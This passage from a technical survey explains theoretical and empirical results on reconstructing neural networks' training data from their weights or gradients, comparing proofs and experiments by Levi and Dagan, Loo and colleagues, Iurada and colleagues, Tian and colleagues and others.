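Levi and Dagan avoid testing every possible example for one learning problem, estimating an average. The inputs are vectors whose $d$ entries are all $\pm 1/\sqrt d$. The adversary arranges them in $n^2/\delta$ categories. Within a category, a few entries are fixed, and the rest are divided into $d^{1/4}$ blocks, with all entries in a block sharing a sign. The attacker computes a suitably weighted sum of the learned model's entries in each block and takes its sign. These signs give one candidate per category, which the attacker then tests.

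Ignoring constants and logarithms, 10 training examples require $d = 10^8$. With a failure level of 0.01, there are 10,000 categories with 100 blocks each. A category contains about $10^{30}$ possible examples, but the attacker tests only one of them.

Levi and Dagan use a simple defence to show why the adversary must see the learning algorithm before choosing the distribution. If the developers know the distribution in advance, their algorithm can check whether the data's average looks right and, if so, output an answer prepared earlier. That answer is accurate and reveals only that the check succeeded.

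The theorem that applies this construction has a serious problem with its constants. It covers algorithms that come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible loss on every distribution, but only if they use at most $1/(13{,}824\,\varepsilon^2)$ examples. Every example has length 1, so the average of so few examples typically misses the true average by at least $118\varepsilon$. In the adversary's distributions, the true average has a length of only about $7\varepsilon$. An algorithm would have to find its direction quite accurately to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best loss, and the data don't contain enough information for that.

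As printed, the theorem covers no algorithm, and accurate algorithms need hundreds of times as many examples as it allows. It remains unproved that every accurate algorithm for this problem is vulnerable to reconstruction on some distribution. The limit on the number of examples comes from one error term in the proof, so a more careful argument might remove that limit. The general reduction doesn't depend on this part.

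### Combining the two theorems

Neither paper addresses whether the test for nearly orthogonal examples could be used in the reduction, so the answer below is calculated from their theorems and is not a published result.

Suppose the adversary draws a million random points from the sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, and the developers draw 100 of them and train a two-layer ReLU network to an exact KKT point. The theorem of Smorodinsky and colleagues, applied as stated, doesn't give a low enough false-positive rate. Two draws from the list are the same point with probability $1/N = \delta/n^2$, and identical points are not orthogonal, so the first assumption holds only if $\tau$ is at least $\delta$, or 0.01. The theorem then allows fresh examples to fail the bound with a probability of 4%, but the reduction needs that probability to be at most one in a hundred million.

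The proof supports a stronger result than the theorem, because it uses randomness only to ensure that the examples are nearly orthogonal. If every pair of different points on the list is close enough to orthogonal, the three steps hold with certainty for any training set drawn from it. Every training example then has an output of exactly $m$ or $-m$, and every other point on the list has an output smaller in absolute value. The same point can be drawn more than once as long as its copies have the same label, because they act as one example with a combined multiplier.

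The test then identifies every training example with no false positives, so both conditions of the reduction hold. The attacker queries the network on the whole list and keeps the points that tie for the largest output. The attacker thus recovers the entire training set without knowing the weights or the margin.

A list of a million points has about $5 \times 10^{11}$ pairs. With 99% probability, the largest inner product among them is at most about $7.7\sqrt d$, so the inequalities in the proof require about 9 million dimensions. A three-megapixel colour photograph has that many numbers, but photographs aren't close to orthogonal to one another.

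The argument fails without the list. If the developers draw their examples from the whole sphere, any finite list prepared in advance will, with probability 1, contain none of them. The attacker could instead look for approximate copies by testing a grid of points, an approach Levi and Dagan discuss for continuous data in general. But in 10,000 dimensions, a grid needs more than $10^{3000}$ points to come within half a radius of every point on the sphere. The membership test requires high dimension, which makes an exhaustive list too long to test. Levi and Dagan's own test has the same problem, and they claim no complete theorem for continuous data.

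Searching for inputs that pass the test doesn't help either, because the low false-positive rate applies only to candidates chosen independently of the network. An attacker can move any distance from a training example, at right angles to all the training examples, without changing the network's output, as in the fourth theorem of Refael and colleagues. With 20 examples in 10,000 dimensions, there are 9,980 such independent directions, and every point along them passes the test.

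## Proved reconstruction for wide networks with known starting weights

Researchers have proved that an attacker can recover a whole high-dimensional training set under a different kind of training, in which the weights stay close to their starting values. The proof applies only when the developers train with squared error and the attacker knows the starting weights.

### The nearest solution that fits the data

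The simplest case is the model $f(x) = a + bx$, with starting weights $a = b = 1$ and one training example, $x = 2$ with target 5. The output is 3 at first, so gradient descent raises both weights, and it always moves $b$ twice as far as $a$. It stops at $a = 1.4$ and $b = 1.8$. Infinitely many other pairs fit the example, such as $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, but this pair is the nearest to the starting weights.

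An attacker who knows the starting weights can divide the two changes, $0.8/0.4$, and get the training input, 2. Dividing the final weights gives 1.29 instead. If training had stopped halfway, the changes would have been 0.4 and 0.2, and their ratio would still be 2.

The same thing happens in any model whose output is a linear function of its weights. The gradient $g(x)$ of the output at an input $x$ then never changes, so every training step adds multiples of the same vectors. The total change in the weights is

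$$\Delta\theta = \sum_i \alpha_i\, g(x_i), \qquad \alpha = K^{-1}(y - f_0), \qquad K_{ij} = g(x_i)\cdot g(x_j),$$

where $y$ lists the targets and $f_0$ the outputs before training. Of all the weights that fit the data, gradient descent reaches those closest to the starting weights. This is called the minimum-norm bias.

The sum resembles the stationarity condition but involves no margin, so every training example contributes unless its coefficient $\alpha_i$ is zero. A coefficient is zero only if training on the other examples alone would make the model predict that example's target exactly.

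Two kinds of network behave this way. In a random feature model, developers draw the first layer at random, leave it fixed and train only the output weights $\theta_j$:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \theta_j\, \phi(v_j \cdot x)$$

Here $\phi$ is the activation function and the $v_j$ are the random weights. The output is exactly linear in the trained weights.

The other kind is a very wide network whose layers are all trained. It has so many weights that each needs to move only slightly to change the output, so the gradients $g(x)$ hardly change during training. The network's neural tangent kernel, $k(x, x') = g(x)\cdot g(x')$, measures the similarity of two inputs by their gradients. As the width goes to infinity, the kernel stops depending on the random starting weights and stays fixed throughout training.

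### Recovery in the limit of infinite width

Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reconstruction Attacks with the Neural Tangent Kernel and Dataset Distillation*, turned this into an attack. It searches for candidates $\hat x_j$ and coefficients $\hat\alpha_j$ that minimize

$$\Big\lVert \Delta\theta - \sum_j \hat\alpha_j\, g(\hat x_j) \Big\rVert^2 .$$

They proved that if the training inputs lie on a sphere and this loss goes to zero as the width goes to infinity, the candidates converge to the training set.

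The proof treats the training set as a collection of points, each with a weight $\alpha_i$, and the candidates as another. Multiplying out the loss gives

$$\sum_{i,l} \alpha_i\alpha_l\, k(x_i, x_l) \;-\; 2\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i\hat\alpha_j\, k(x_i, \hat x_j) \;+\; \sum_{j,l} \hat\alpha_j\hat\alpha_l\, k(\hat x_j, \hat x_l),$$

so the images enter only through the kernel. This quantity is a squared distance between the two collections, known as the maximum mean discrepancy. If it is zero, then $\sum_i \alpha_i h(x_i) = \sum_j \hat\alpha_j h(\hat x_j)$ for every function $h$ that one can build from the kernel.

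A kernel is universal if those functions can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on the sphere. One of them is therefore close to a narrow bump that equals 1 at $x_1$ and 0 at all the other training points. Its weighted sum over the training set is about $\alpha_1$, so its weighted sum over the candidates must be too, and some candidate must lie where the bump is non-zero. Since the bump can be arbitrarily narrow, a candidate must sit at $x_1$. The same argument works for every training example with a non-zero weight.

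The result depends on the kernel being universal, a property that Loo and colleagues take from earlier work. A two-layer ReLU network without biases doesn't have a universal kernel, because $g(x) - g(-x)$ is linear in $x$. As a result, if three training points 120 degrees apart on a circle have equal weights, their three opposites produce exactly the same $\Delta\theta$, at any width. Training the biases removes this ambiguity, and the networks in the experiments had biases.

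### What the attack recovered from finite networks

Loo and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 to 4,096 neurons on 20 to 500 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, using starting weights of the usual size. They matched each training image to a different candidate and didn't average or rescale the candidates. The best reconstructions from the widest networks were almost indistinguishable from the originals.

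For a given width, reconstruction quality was good up to some number of images and then fell sharply. The attack recovered about 80 of the 200 MNIST digits used to train a network with 1,024 neurons per layer. The number recovered rose with width, and also when the researchers trained a linearized network, whose output was forced to stay linear in the weights. The more a network's kernel changed during training, the worse the reconstructions were, as expected if the theorem explains the attack's success.

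Stopping training early usually helped the attacker, even when the network still fitted its targets badly. As in the two-weight example, the change in the weights is a weighted sum of the same gradients at every point in training. Loo and colleagues suggest that stopping early also gives the kernel less time to change, and that the examples contribute more equally early in training.

The examples that take longest to fit are the easiest to recover, because $\alpha_i$ is proportional to the network's error on example $i$ summed over training. The correlation between the size of $\alpha_i$ and the reconstruction error ranged from −0.44 to −0.75. Deleting the most exposed images doesn't solve the problem, because other images became easy to reconstruct when the researchers repeatedly removed the 20 easiest and retrained.

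With too few candidates (20 for 500 images), the search mostly produced blends that looked like averages of a class rather than actual training examples. These blends still clearly contain information about the training set. A network trained on 20 such blends, made from MNIST, classified 88% of new digits correctly, compared with 74% for one trained on 20 random training images.

At a width of about 1,000, the attack beat the best published MNIST reconstructions of Haim and colleagues for the first 50 images, after which both were poor. On CIFAR-10 it did worse, although wider or linearized networks closed the gap. Haim and colleagues didn't use the starting weights, but they had tuned their settings against the training images, while Loo and colleagues used the same settings throughout.

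### A threshold for the number of weights

Real networks have finite width, so a useful theorem has to include how many weights are enough. Iurada and colleagues studied this for the random feature model, with $n$ training examples of $d$ numbers each and $p$ trained weights. They argue that reconstruction becomes possible once $p$ is well above $nd$. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, $nd$ is $100 \times 3{,}072 = 307{,}200$, although 100 weights are enough to fit the labels. With 3,072,000 weights, they recovered all 100 images in good quality.

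In this model, the gradient $g(x)$ is the feature vector $\varphi(x)$, the list of the $p$ values $\phi(v_j \cdot x)$. Their main theorem assumes that the attacker has $n$ candidates whose feature vectors have every $\varphi(x_i)$ in their span. If $p$ is also large compared with $nd\log^2 d$, each candidate must be close to some training example, meaning that the distance between them is small compared with their length.

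The proof uses the fact that the candidates' feature vectors and the training examples' feature vectors span the same $n$-dimensional space, so each candidate's feature vector is a combination of those of the training examples. If the linear part of the features is left out and the overlap between two feature vectors is scaled to be 1 for identical inputs, the overlap is an average of third and higher powers of the cosine of the angle between the inputs. The proof shows that each training example's coefficient in the combination is close to its overlap with the candidate, and that the squares of the coefficients add up to about 1. A blend of several examples gives a smaller sum. For example, two training examples at right angles to each other, each 45 degrees from the candidate, have overlaps of at most 0.35, so their squares add up to at most 0.25. The sum can reach 1 only if one training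 example points in almost the same direction as the candidate or in the opposite one. The proof has to establish this for every possible candidate at once, and the threshold comes from the errors in its estimates, which are of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

The activation has to be nonlinear. With a linear one, the normalized sums and differences of training examples would span the same space as the examples themselves.

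The theorem leaves two gaps. First, several candidates might be close to the same training example, leaving other examples unrecovered. Iurada and colleagues rule this out only for $n = 2$. The second gap is more serious. As noted earlier, an attacker can get only one vector in the space of training features from the trained weights, so the attack searches for candidates whose features span a space containing that vector. Iurada and colleagues leave open whether every exact solution of this search is the training set.

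Their experiments suggest that it usually is, above the threshold. They ran every search until its loss was zero up to rounding error. Below about $nd$ weights, the reconstructed images were wrong, so the equations had other solutions. Above that number, the candidates' features spanned nearly all the training features, though the search required only one vector to be in their span.

With ReLUs, which the theorem doesn't cover, some images came back as photographic negatives. Since $[-z]_+ = [z]_+ - z$, the features of an image and its negative differ only by a linear term. Adding a tanh (a smooth, S-shaped function) to the ReLU removed this ambiguity.

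The threshold also appeared in ordinary two-layer networks and residual networks trained on 10 images, when the researchers counted only the weights in the last layer. Reaching the threshold with those weights alone requires a very wide network. To recover 100 CIFAR-10 images from a ten-class network, they used $4nd$ weights in the last layer, which required 122,880 neurons. By comparison, the main network of Haim and colleagues had 1,000 weights in its last layer.

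Iurada and colleagues suspect that nobody can recover a whole training set from far fewer than $nd$ weights, because at fixed precision the weights hold too few bits. Such a limit wouldn't protect every individual example. Photographs can also be compressed, so an attacker needs fewer bits than the number of pixel values suggests.

### A guarantee at finite width

*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* closes the more serious gap, at the price of much wider networks. Its main theorem starts from the trained weights alone and concerns the same search in a random feature model, with random biases added. The assumptions are:

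- The training examples lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ and are at least $\Delta$ apart.
- The activation is not a polynomial, and both it and its derivative are bounded. Tanh qualifies, but the ReLU doesn't.
- The output weights start at zero and training reaches an exact fit.
- Every $\alpha_i$ has size at least $c > 0$.
- The attacker solves the search problem exactly.

If the network is wide enough, then with probability $1 - \delta$ every training example has a reconstruction within distance $\Delta$. The theorem still applies if $\Delta$ is half the smallest distance between training examples, in which case no single reconstruction can be that close to two of them, so each example has a different reconstruction.

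The proof adapts the argument for infinite width. With $p$ random neurons, the kernel is an average of $p$ independent terms, so it is close to its infinite-width limit with high probability. Covering the sphere with a fine grid extends this to all pairs of inputs at once. If the two kernels differ by at most $\varepsilon$, a search that reaches zero loss has matched the two collections up to a distance of

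$$\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\big(\lVert\alpha\rVert_1 + \lVert\hat\alpha\rVert_1\big),$$

where $\lVert\alpha\rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the $\alpha_i$. The bump test still works if this is small enough compared with $c$. Up to a numerical constant and logarithms, the required width is

$$p \;\gtrsim\; C^2 M^4\, d\, \left(\frac{\lVert\alpha\rVert_1 + \lVert\hat\alpha\rVert_1}{c}\right)^{4}.$$

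$M$ is the bound on the activation, and $C$ measures how hard it is to build the bumps from the kernel. The paper doesn't estimate $C$, which grows as the bumps get narrower.

The bound contains the attack's coefficients $\hat\alpha$, so we can evaluate it only after running the attack. The bound needs these coefficients because two nearly identical candidates with huge coefficients of opposite sign could imitate an example that lies somewhere else.

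The required width is also very large. Every $\alpha_i$ is at least $c$ in size, so the fraction in brackets is at least $n$, and the width grows at least like $d\,n^4$ instead of $nd$. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, tanh and a 99% chance of success, the full formula requires more than $10^{15}$ neurons, even if every unknown quantity in it takes its smallest possible value. The experiments of Iurada and colleagues succeeded with about three million neurons. The theorem shows that some finite width is enough, but it doesn't explain why the attack works at the much smaller widths people have tried.

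### Searching in fewer dimensions

If the training data lie in an $r$-dimensional subspace and the attacker knows that subspace, $r$ replaces $d$ in the bound. The weights of a random first layer have the same distribution in every direction, so restricted to the subspace the layer behaves like a random first layer for $r$-dimensional inputs. Any 100 images span at most 100 dimensions, so knowing the subspace always lowers the bound when there are fewer examples than pixel values. For the 100 CIFAR-10 images, the bound falls to about 50 trillion neurons.

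An attacker can often find the subspace that the training data span. Without weight decay, training changes the first layer's weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs, so a singular value decomposition of the total change gives this subspace. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, searching only within it reduces the unknowns per image from 3,072 to 100.

This trick can't be used in the model that the theorem covers, because a random feature model's first layer never changes. The paper tested it on ReLU networks without biases and with all layers trained, which fall outside the theorem in several ways. On artificial data that filled 30 of 60 dimensions, searching within the estimated subspace worked with networks about half as wide as the ordinary search needed. This is roughly the reduction expected if the threshold is $nr$ weights instead of $nd$. Searching within the estimated subspace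 also did as well as searching within the true one.

The method also worked reasonably well on CIFAR-10 for networks with five layers. Using the weights of all layers helped in moderately wide networks, but in the widest ones, using only the last layer gave better results and took much less computing time.

### What the attacker has to know and to solve

The starting weights are the hardest thing for an attacker to get. Loo and colleagues say their attack is useless against a network trained from scratch if the attacker lacks them. But developers often fine-tune public models, whose weights anyone can download, and participants in federated learning receive the weights repeatedly during training. When Loo and colleagues fine-tuned a public ResNet-18 on one to five images per class, they recovered some of the images, at limited quality.

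A random feature model is a special case in which the released model includes the random first layer. An attacker who also knows that the output weights started at zero needs no other information.

Assuming that the data lie on a sphere fixes the length of each example, which can't be determined from the weights of a ReLU network without biases. The assumption holds if developers scale every image to the same length, and the attacker then recovers each image up to its overall contrast. Loo and colleagues didn't scale their images and still got good reconstructions.

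The theorems also assume that the attacker can solve a non-convex search problem, and none of the three papers proves that gradient descent will solve it. An attacker on a random feature model can at least check the result, because the true training set gives a loss of exactly zero, so a search that stops well above zero has failed. The attack of Haim and colleagues has no such test, because even the true images leave an unknown error in their networks.

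### Simulating the whole of training

In most networks, the gradients change during training. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Simulating Training Dynamics to Reconstruct Training Data from Deep Neural Networks*, using the average cosine similarity between an example's gradients at different times. It was 0.91 to 0.95 for fully connected networks, rising with width, but 0.60 for a ResNet-18. A sum of gradients taken at either the starting or the final weights is therefore a poor description of training like the ResNet-18's.

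Their attack therefore repeats the training. It begins with random noise in place of the training images, trains a copy of the network on this noise from the true starting weights, and compares the copy's final weights with the real ones. It then adjusts the images to bring the two sets of weights closer and trains the copy again from the same starting weights. A penalty favours smooth images.

The comparison below gives the average SSIM on CIFAR-10.

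| Attack | Fully connected network, 100 images | ResNet-18, 50 images |
|---|---|---|
| Buzaglo and colleagues | 0.143 | 0.030 |
| Loo and colleagues | 0.138 | 0.077 |
| Tian and colleagues | 0.337 | 0.198 |

The attack of Buzaglo and colleagues was at a disadvantage because it doesn't use the starting weights and works best after training with weight decay or from small starting weights. Even the best averages are below 0.4, the threshold that Buzaglo and colleagues used for a good reconstruction, although many of the pictures are recognisable. In a test with 20 images, the best setting of the smoothness penalty raised the average from 0.184 to 0.314.

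An attacker doesn't have to know the training settings exactly. Tian and colleagues got similar results with the wrong batch size, as long as they chose the learning rate that made the loss fall fastest in the first 50 steps. When they used 60 candidates to reconstruct 40 training images, the extra candidates turned into odd-looking pictures that had little influence on the simulated training.

Runkel and colleagues also optimized images through a simulated training run, but when they started from noise, they got noise back. The attack of Tian and colleagues recovered training images from noise. It mostly worked when started from other photographs too, though the backgrounds kept traces of those photographs. The simulated training begins at the true starting weights, so the candidate images have to move the copy in the same overall direction as the real images moved the original network,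 not merely leave the final weights unchanged.

No theorem covers this attack. It has to keep the entire simulated training run in memory, and its reconstructions get worse as the training set grows. With 120 images, the average SSIM was 0.12, and Tian and colleagues put the practical limit at about 100 images.

### A single gradient and an efficient algorithm

Wang and colleagues prove more about the search, for an attacker who has the gradient from one training step at random weights. In a two-layer network, the derivative of the loss with respect to neuron $j$'s output weight is

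$$G(w_j) = \sum_i r_i\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x_i),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation and $r_i$ the network's error on example $i$. Each neuron thus gives the value of one unknown function $G$ at a random point $w_j$. Averages of these values reveal the function's derivatives. In one dimension, for instance, the average of $w\,G(w)$ over normally distributed $w$ equals the average slope of $G$. A similar average with a cubic polynomial gives the third derivatives, which are a weighted sum of the tensors $x_i \otimes x_i \otimes x_i$. As with cubic networks, such a tensor can be taken apart into the individual examples. For ReLUs the average third derivative is zero, so the method uses the fourth.

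The algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of examples times the width times $d$, and no search can get stuck. The theorem requires:

- linearly independent examples of length 1
- a width of at least the order of $d$
- at most about $d^{1/4}$ examples, which for CIFAR-10 is seven

The reconstruction error shrinks like $\sqrt{d/m}$ for a network with $m$ neurons. The main experiments used only two artificial examples and 5,000 neurons.

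The output weights of a random feature model have the same form as this gradient, with $\alpha_i$ in place of $r_i$, so the same algorithm should recover a very small training set from the final weights in polynomial time, provided the $\alpha_i$ aren't too unequal. This is an inference from the formulas, not a published theorem, but it suggests that the non-convex search isn't always necessary.

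### Why the margin-based attack remains unproved

Shen and colleagues point out that the attacks by Haim and colleagues and by Loo and colleagues minimize losses of the same form. The proofs don't carry over to the setting of the margin theorem, because they rely on the random starting weights, whose influence disappears in that theorem's limit.

Refael and colleagues can split a training example, replacing it with two others, if all three switch on the same neurons. When the neurons point in random directions, two inputs at an angle of $\beta$ radians fall on opposite sides of a given neuron with probability $\beta/\pi$. Among 1,000 neurons, at least one is likely to separate the inputs once the angle reaches about 0.2 degrees, so only splits too small to see are possible. At the margin limit, by contrast, no neuron responds to movement at right angles to the data, so the split can be arbitrarily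 wide.

Real networks can lie between the two cases. When Loo and colleagues ran Haim and colleagues' attack, the squared norm of the network's weights rose from about 333 to 377 during training. They concluded that the network had probably not reached a KKT point, because the final weights still consisted mostly of their starting values.

With PyTorch's default settings, however, nearly all of the starting squared length of 333 would belong to the million weights between the hidden layers, and only about 0.03 to the first layer, which Haim and colleagues had made very small. Gradient flow increases the squared length of every layer in such a network by the same amount, about 15 here. After training, the first layer would therefore consist almost entirely of what it learned from the training images, while the middle layer would still be close to its random start. This may be why the attack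 succeeds on a network that satisfies neither set of assumptions.

A proof for such a network would have to handle neurons whose directions depend on the training data. Shen and colleagues do this for polynomial activations, but they have to assume that the trained neurons point in sufficiently varied directions. No one has yet proved that the attack of Haim and colleagues must recover at least one training example from a ReLU network with high-dimensional inputs.
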